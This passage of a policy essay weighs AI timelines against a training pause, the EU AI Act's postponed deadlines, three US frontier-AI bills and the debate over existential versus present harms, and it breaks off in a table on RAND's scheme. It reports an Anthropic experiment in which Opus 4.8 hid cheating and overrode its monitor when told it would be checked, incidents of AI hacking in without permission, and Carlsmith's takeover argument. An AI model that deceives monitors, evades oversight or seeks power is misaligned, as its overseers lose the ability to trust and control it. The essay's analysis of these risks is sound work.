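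This argument depends on what rivals do, so neither an earlier date nor a higher level of AI would settle it. It also opposes only a unilateral pause, and the AI Futures Project wants a joint one. A company could still pause briefly on its own. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a six-month lead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but it couldn't do this many times.

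The deeper disagreement is about how much careful work can achieve. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. How capable the AI is matters most to this disagreement. Two people could agree that a system will arrive in 2028 and still disagree about whether good engineering could control it.

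### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture behind the call for a pause. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but stayed under human control. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Better AI methods affect the world only after companies turn them into products and people change how they work.
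2. These later steps take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need evidence that a system is reliable before they trust it.
3. An AI system would therefore have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it much power, and people would have many chances to find its faults.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as better defences against cyberattacks and closer monitoring of how people use AI. It opposes restricting who can have powerful AI, because that would concentrate power and make society depend on a few companies' safeguards. It also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI is a normal technology.

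This argument fits the slow adoption of medical AI better than it fits AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it, without a regulator's approval or a customer's consent. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. That work requires considerable trust, and AI took it on within a few years rather than decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that speeding up a company's research does not give AI power over anything else. AI would still need access to banks, factories and armies, whose owners are more cautious. But the three hacking incidents show that AI can sometimes gain access without the owner's permission, though the incidents fell far short of a takeover.

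Their argument depends very little on when a laboratory first builds highly capable AI, because diffusion would still be slow afterwards. It depends more on how capable AI becomes. They doubt that AI will far surpass people at skills such as forecasting and persuasion, which could help it gain power. AI already matches or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. This is some evidence against their view, though matching people is much less alarming than far surpassing them.

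Someone who expects superintelligence next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive could both support resilience measures such as DNA screening and better computer security. They would disagree about whether to stop training, because a pause would protect people from takeover but do little about harms from AI that is already in use.

### Would AI seek power?

Another group of sceptics doubts that advanced AI would try to take over at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070:

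1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI that can plan and act.
2. People will have strong incentives to build it.
3. Aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps usually rest on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI with almost any goal will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that AI will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, someone would have to show that AI will want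 power so much, and care so little about everything else, that it will disempower humanity to get it.

Small experiments have produced AI with the wrong goals. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in new settings with many keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems are very simple and that language models understand human values much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused. Thorstad also argues that the leading mathematical attempts to prove that AI will seek power do not establish the strong claim Carlsmith needs.

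However, a good answer in conversation is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can correctly identify an action as wrong and still take it. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8 is more informative, and it partly supports each side. When told that someone would check for cheating, the model often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor. But when nothing suggested that it was being scored or graded, it still seemed well aligned. Bad training had taught it to deceive people in one kind of situation without making it seek power in general.

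The effect of Thorstad's argument is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first of Carlsmith's steps comes true in some period, and an 80% chance of each later step, assuming the earlier ones (all invented). The chance of catastrophe is then:

0.5 × 0.8^5 ≈ 16%

If new evidence makes the first step certain, the result doubles to about 33%. If Thorstad then persuades us that the chance of power-seeking is 8% instead of 80%, the result falls to 3.3%. His argument lowers the priority of this risk at any date, even if AI keeps improving. Thorstad expects more capable systems to misunderstand their goals less often. If he is right, greater capability could reduce this particular danger.

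Even 3.3% is a very high chance of losing everything, so a sceptic would need to put the risk much lower to justify ignoring it. Catastrophe could also happen without a misaligned, power-seeking AI. In the August report, Anthropic warned that an authoritarian regime could use a self-reinforcing lead in AI to gain a major military advantage.

### What a pause would cost

A long pause would delay any benefits of advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that AI might help to cure. AI might also reduce other existential risks, for example by detecting new pandemics early or speeding up vaccine development.

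About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. If we count only the lives of people alive today, a one-year pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. If AI would also remove other extinction risks of 0.1% a year (another invented figure), either threshold rises by up to 0.1 points.

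This objection depends on how capable AI becomes, because a chatbot that helps with office work would not save many of these lives. It depends much less on when AI reaches that level, since a year's delay does about as much harm in 2045 as in 2027. Advanced AI could also increase some of the same risks, possibly including biological weapons, which would make waiting less harmful.

The objection is stronger against a very long pause than a short one. Suppose the first year of a pause would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points, and each later year would lower it by half as much as the year before, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. At the optimistic threshold of 0.75 percentage points, the pause should end after two years. At 0.075, it should last five. People who give weight to future generations would accept a longer pause, because extinction would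 also prevent everyone who might have lived later.

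## Legislation: how the EU and the US Congress set dates for different risks

Only governments can make every company pause or take the same precautions, and lawmakers who write such rules must decide when the rules take effect. The European Union has set different dates for different AI risks, and in 2026 it postponed some of those dates. The US Congress is considering three major bills on the most advanced AI, and one would delay most of its protections by 18 months.

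### The order of risks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, and its rules start in stages, as the law firm Cooley explains. Many of its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which can be standalone, such as software that ranks job applicants, or part of products such as medical devices. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for the most powerful.

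An amendment to the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main changes, which include new bans and later deadlines for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Main harms they address | Original start | Start after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bans, such as on social scoring | Manipulation and unfair treatment | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
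| General-purpose models | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-made content | Deception | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, except that older systems have until December 2, 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | Sexual abuse and loss of privacy | None | December 2, 2026 |
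| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring, credit, policing and biometrics | Unfair decisions and intrusive surveillance | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts | Physical injury | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Under the original schedule, enforcement against developers of general-purpose models would have begun on the same day as the rules for hiring software. The hiring rules now start 16 months after that enforcement begins. If the schedule is a ranking of risks, the EU has put the extreme dangers of the most powerful models ahead of unfair hiring decisions, even though employers already use AI to screen applicants.

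The ranking probably depended more on how hard each set of rules was to prepare. A company can comply with the ban on nudification apps by not offering one, so the ban could start about four months after it became law. Developers of general-purpose models could follow a code of practice published in July 2025, but makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for technical standards.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

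For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate but does not say how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to supply such details in 2025, but they were late. A company that followed the approved standards could presume that it was complying. In November 2025 the European Commission argued that applying the requirements on time, without the standards and with many national regulators not yet in place, would greatly increase companies' costs.

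The Commission first proposed making the start date depend on the standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or 12 months after for AI in products. At the latest, they would have applied on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The trade association Leaseurope reports that Parliament and ministers dropped the link to standards and adopted fixed dates in June 2026.

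Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they can make people wait longer for protection. If standards were ready in January 2027, the Commission's version would have brought in the hiring rules that July, five months earlier than the final law does.

Privacy regulators objected to the delay in a joint opinion in January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy authorities, and the privacy supervisor for the EU's own institutions. They supported making the law easier to apply. But because of the "rapid evolution of the AI landscape", they asked lawmakers to keep delays as short as possible and to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

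They also opposed a proposal to let companies skip registering a system in a high-risk category if the companies themselves judged that it was not high-risk. This would have given companies a reason to claim the exemption and avoid public scrutiny. The Commission also wanted to let more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI. The regulators wanted to allow this only where the bias could do serious harm, because using such data to check for bias can put people's privacy at risk.

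Missing standards and compliance costs explain the EU's new dates much better than forecasts of AI capability, which do not seem to have decided them. The fixed dates are the ones the Commission proposed as a last resort in November 2025, and they did not change when the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in April 2026. The privacy regulators mentioned the speed of AI progress, but as a reason to delay less.

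Hiring software is already in use, so leaving out forecasts of future capability was reasonable. A forecast of how many employers will use the software matters more. At today's level of use, a 16-month delay allows about 1.3 years' worth of the harm that the rules would prevent. If use doubled every year (an invented rate), the delay would allow about 2.2 years' worth of harm at today's level. But if companies without standards would have complied only half as well, starting on time would have prevented only half of that harm.

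So the failed forecast in this case was about how long it would take to write standards. The Spanish law firm Garrigues notes that the amendment delaying the first high-risk rules appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, only nine days before they were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which those that bet on a delay had avoided. More companies may bet on a delay next time, which makes the December 2027 deadline less credible.

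### Three bills in Congress

In the United States, lawmakers talk much more about how quickly AI is improving. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues that AI is advancing far more rapidly than people first assumed and cites cases in which developers lost control of AI agents. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, decided to support a federal bill after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity, according to a commentary from LawAI. Both were reacting mostly to what AI had already done, so their reasons for acting would hold even if people disagreed about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

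Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

- The FRONTIER Act, in Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers' work.
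- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent checkers.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions.

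The SAFE draft also addresses AI that speeds up AI research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

All three bills focus on severe dangers from advanced models. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It counts only incidents involving weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or AI that evades control. Mass unemployment would not count, however much income people lost, and neither would biased hiring, which is a high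 priority in the EU law.

Consumer groups want stronger rules than the FRONTIER Act's. In a September letter, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards, make independent evaluations mandatory and preserve states' right to go further. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published the letter. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with national ones. None of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

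State laws are useful when the timing is uncertain because they can protect people before a federal law takes effect. California, for instance, already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### How much could happen in 18 months

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous AI almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures, including the power to limit automated AI research, would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would take effect in June 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the limits on automated AI research could apply.

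We can compare this wait with an early, a middle and a late forecast. For the early forecast, we use the midpoint, 50%, of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Assuming the chance is the same each month until the AI arrives, that is about 5% a month. Toby Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. LEAP's experts give an overall chance of about 20% that AGI will arrive by 2039. We spread each of these last two probabilities evenly over its period.

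| Forecast | Chance of arrival within 6 months | Within 18 months | Within 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | 27% | 62% | 80% |
| Toby Ord | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| LEAP's experts | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The AI Futures Project's full forecast range is 45–77% within 18 months. The LEAP figures are probably too high, because experts who expect AGI around 2050 are unlikely to think it as probable in 2027 as in 2038. The three forecasts also use different milestones, but this cannot explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

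The last column shows what happens if Congress takes another year to pass the bill, which would not be unusual. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

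Whether Congress should cut the wait from 18 months to six depends partly on when the AI is likely to arrive. Suppose the rules would be only 80% as effective if written quickly (an invented figure), and would do no good if they came after the AI. On the early forecast, the quick rules have a 73% chance of being ready in time and the careful ones 38%. Multiplying 73% by 0.8 gives 58%, so the quick rules prevent more harm on average. On LEAP's forecast, the same calculation gives 79% for the quick rules and 98% for the careful ones, so the careful rules prevent more harm.

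The best choice here therefore depends on which forecast of the date one accepts. Under the early forecast, quick rules are better if they are at least a little over half as effective as careful ones, but under LEAP's forecast they are better only if they are more than 98% as effective.

Congress can avoid part of this choice by starting different powers at different times, as the SAFE draft does. An emergency order is fairly simple to authorise, while evaluators need offices, staff and secure access to models. But the Secretary has to learn that a system is dangerous before halting it. If the government evaluators are among the measures that wait 18 months, the Secretary would have to rely until then on reports from companies, outside auditors and whistleblowers. Starting incident reporting and a small team of evaluators early would make the emergency power much more useful.

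The White House can move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A later president could drop such a requirement just as quickly, as happened to the 2023 order on DNA screening.

### Dates, triggers and regulators

The EU's high-risk rules start on a fixed date. Lawmakers can instead use a *capability trigger*, the legal counterpart of a company's capability threshold, or let a regulator decide when rules start.

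| Method | Speed | Predictability for companies | If AI advances sooner than expected | If it advances later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | Needs no detection of danger | High, unless lawmakers move the date | Protection comes too late | Companies pay before the danger exists |
| Capability trigger | Depends on how soon someone detects the capability | Companies know the test but not when they will meet it | The rules start sooner too | Companies pay little until the rules are needed |
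| Regulator's powers | Slow to set up, then potentially fast | Low | The regulator can tighten the rules | The regulator can wait or relax them |

Suppose a law's protections against a future AI capability take effect in 2030. If the capability arrives in 2028, people go two years without protection, and if it arrives in 2035, companies bear five years of unnecessary costs. If the law instead gave companies 90 days to comply once the capability was detected, people would be unprotected for 90 days in both cases, provided someone detected it immediately. That is much better than two years, but still too long if a system escapes control in its first week.

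Abilities are hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for automated research, so lawmakers often use computing power instead. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses a systemic risk. Anyone with access to the training records can check whether a model exceeds these thresholds, but the thresholds become less useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers could match a model that needs 10^26 calculations today with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below the American threshold.

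The July FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to take such improvements into account, but allows it only to raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if models of that size turn out to be harmless, but if smaller models become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can also designate a model below it, so a wrong forecast is easier to correct.

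The July bill also leaves out some developers, because its main duties apply only to companies that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that spent $5 billion developing superintelligence but sold nothing would be exempt from these duties. Revenue is a reasonable test if the worry is what customers will do with a model, but it is a poor test for loss of control, which could happen before a company sells anything.

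Delegation can fix mistakes like these without a new law, but not always quickly. The July bill gives the regulator 180 days to write its first rules, and developers a year to publish safety frameworks that meet them. The regulator must also follow the usual federal procedure, which normally includes public comment. Any change to the thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, that delay alone leaves about a one-in-four chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before the new threshold applies.

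The SAFE draft would give the regulator more discretion. Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A company planning a new data centre might worry about this, since CAISI could later limit how much computing power the company may use for training.

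A fixed date is usually best for a harm that is already happening, such as biased hiring, because companies know when they have to be ready. The date should allow for late standards, perhaps by requiring record-keeping and registration first and setting accuracy requirements later. For a danger that may arrive in 2027 or 2050, a trigger or a regulator is better, because a wrong forecast does less damage.

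Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model without approval, so an unprepared regulator would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. The SAFE draft instead gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt a dangerous system, which keeps running until the Secretary acts. If AI advances faster than the regulator can hire staff, the MONITOR Act's licence is safer for the public. But as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the licence covers only release, so a company could still run an unapproved model internally.

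## Attention: whether existential risk crowds out present harms

The main AI bills in Congress focus on severe dangers from advanced models, not on harms such as biased hiring. Critics see this as part of a wider pattern in which talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms. Others worry that so much effort goes to present harms that too few people prepare for larger ones.

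### The distraction claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause training of AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter ignored harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks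 to help people recognise synthetic media.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, explain the reasoning behind the claim that existential risk crowds out present harms. Talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe can't help people suffering now, many of them in marginalised communities.

Critics still claim that existential risk draws attention away from present harms, even though AI has improved enormously since 2023. Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Mills (2026) reports a similar complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Ball blames the AI industry for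 the extinction story in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) connects the claim that existential risk crowds out present harms to AGI timelines. Industry leaders describe AGI as near enough to justify investing now, but too far away for anyone to hold them to their promises. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks changes in their predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. On this view, fears of extinction make AI companies look like humanity's guardians, while bias, pollution and lost jobs get less attention.

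Companies have a motive to give exciting dates for AGI, but the paper is theoretical and does not test whether those dates move with funding rounds. One of its own examples is evidence against such a link: in 2011, long before the current investment boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI, has also moved its dates, first later and then earlier.

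### The opposite claim

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial and to other critics who want to push existential risk aside. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly opposes labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority, or waiting to address a risk until it is immediate.

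The best argument for this position is that some safeguards take a long time to develop. A government that funds work only on harms it can already see will start those safeguards too late to prevent a permanent loss of control.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

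Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

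The existential headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
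| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, a 5% threshold would produce about three false positives among that many tests.

The −0.42 result is what the distraction claim predicts, and it narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The better reason to doubt it is that the larger third study did not replicate it. The third study's 95% interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 would be surprising. However, the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually explain. Half the participants in the second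 study were British, and every participant rated only one statement about immediate risks instead of all of them, so the difference may come from the sample or the questions.

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so within ten years. The time limit probably contributed to the difference in likelihood, because someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should rate it as unlikely within ten years, however worried they are.

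*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Later research supports parts of the finding but does not repeat the test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk, if AI development goes ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after. This confirms that warnings can raise concern about catastrophe among people who attend such talks, but it is little evidence of whether they distract people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages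 have not produced sustained public mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health do raise concern. If they are right, extinction warnings are unlikely to draw much public attention away from other issues, and people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

### Concern can grow, but a working day can't

The experiments show that one worry need not replace another in people's minds, but not how institutions divide their resources. A participant can give two risks nine out of ten each, but time that a researcher or legislature devotes to one risk is not available for the other. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their main tests use the ratings.

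The experiments also tested a single reading of five headlines, not years of news coverage. The researchers chose those headlines, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether existential risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

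When experts do have to choose, their choices vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of AI risk worried them most for 2025–2030. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Picking at random would give each risk 12.5%, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The second and third resemble harms that Gebru and colleagues accused the pause letter of ignoring.

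### Who gets the money

Donors give much more to work on catastrophic risks. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. One reason it gives for the increase is that transformative AI is now forecast to arrive sooner. So Belsunces Gonçalves is right that predicted dates affect funding, though here the money goes to reducing the danger.

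Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025, though the list counts some money twice.

The nearest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The $500 million averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of the safety funders' total for 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists DAIR, the research institute where Gebru works, among the first recipients of the group's pooled fund, with a grant of $500,000. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment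 research organisation, was 320 times the size of DAIR's.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because universities and governments also fund research on bias and privacy, and some of the money on Manifund's list goes to present problems, such as AI's effects on young people.

A large funding gap between AI safety and present harms does not show that one took money from the other. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so if it had not funded AI safety, it might well have spent the money on malaria rather than algorithmic bias. Crowding out would be more plausible if funding for present harms had shrunk, but Humanity AI launched in October 2025, during a year in which Coefficient Giving's safety funding more than doubled.

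Competition for staff is more plausible. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and it encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. A small institute that audits hiring software could lose its best engineer to one of those groups.

### Researchers and lawmakers

Published research is divided much more evenly between safety and ethics than funding is. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. The safety papers include work on ordinary reliability problems, so only some of them concern existential risk. For every paper on safety or ethics, there were about 15 on other subjects, which suggests that both camps have more to gain from attracting other AI researchers than from recruiting from each other.

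The two camps seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, although about half of the researchers with two or more papers had done some work that touched on both subjects. Most researchers in both fields seem to ignore the dispute. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify 3,536 papers, checked a sample by hand, and found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. Open attacks were rare, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

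In American state legislatures, present harms get most of the attention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorted that year's AI bills by subject:

| Subject | Share of state AI bills |
| --- | --- |
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated decisions and high-risk AI | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
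| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Even if every bill in the last two rows were about catastrophe, they would make up only 8.3% of the total. The pattern continued in 2026. By March, state lawmakers had introduced 188 bills on deepfakes, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 bills on chatbots, at least a dozen of which became law.

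The total number of state AI bills has also grown. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* records fewer than 200 in 2023, the year of the pause letter, and 1,200 in 2025. Warnings about extinction did not stop states from working on other harms, and may have helped make AI a subject lawmakers wanted to address.

Bill counts are a poor measure of effort, however, because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. In Congress, AI bills can wait months for a place on the House floor, so a long debate about superintelligence could leave no time for a bill on AI in hiring.

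### Measures that help with both

Some policies reduce the competition for attention because they are useful against both kinds of harm. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, is a joint essay by two groups with different forecasts. The *AI 2027* group then had medians of 2030 to 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both groups still agreed that independent auditors should test advanced systems during and after training, that developers should report on their safety measures, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments need more technical expertise.

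Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise find that both fields work on auditing, transparency and weak governance. An auditor with proper access to a model can check whether it marks down applicants with foreign names and whether it helps people make a pathogen. The two tests need different specialists but can use the same legal right of access and the same secure computers.

Incident reporting can also help address both present harms and existential risk, if lawmakers define an incident broadly enough. A system that records only catastrophes will miss biased hiring programs, as well as small escapes by AI agents that could be early signs of a larger one.

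Reducing present harms may lower existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI could make other existential risks worse. For instance, AI-made false news might leave people less willing to believe warnings about a pandemic. The paper doesn't estimate the size of these effects, so it gives little help in deciding how much money to move between work on present harms and work on existential risk.

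Suppose a government sets up a testing agency with 50 staff (all numbers are invented). Thirty do work the agency needs whatever its priorities, such as securing access to models and investigating incidents. The other 20 must specialise in either biased decisions or loss of control. An official who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might put 15 of them on loss of control, and one who expects it in 2050 might put five. They disagree about ten of the 50 jobs, so they could start filling the other 40 before resolving the disagreement.

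### Where the aims conflict

Some decisions can't be divided like this. A long pause in training, for example, would do little to reduce harms from existing software, but negotiating it would take up diplomats' and legislators' time.

The conflict is sharper over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that safety researchers study them mainly as a source of misuse, while ethics researchers are more concerned with who is accountable for them. Openness lets outside researchers examine a model for bias. It also prevents one of the harms Gebru and colleagues listed, control of the technology by a few companies. But it also lets users remove the safeguards that keep a model from helping with weapons.

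The level of capability matters more here than when it arrives. The case for open weights is strong if a model can't help with weapons. If it might, a government could require the developer to give approved researchers access while keeping the weights private. Those researchers could still look for bias, but the company would keep control of the model and, if it dislikes criticism, might try to influence who gets approved.

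## Planning without a settled date: the proposals of RAND and Toby Ord

A testing agency hiring specialists or a donor with a budget to spend this year can't wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. Two proposals from early 2026 are meant for people in this position. Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, sort policies by how much they depend on AGI's arrival date. Toby Ord, in an essay for Forethought, argues that planners should take many possible dates seriously and spread their effort across them.

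### RAND's scheme

Defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for AGI in the same way, and they suggest a different time to act for each kind of policy.

| Kind of policy | When to act | Examples |
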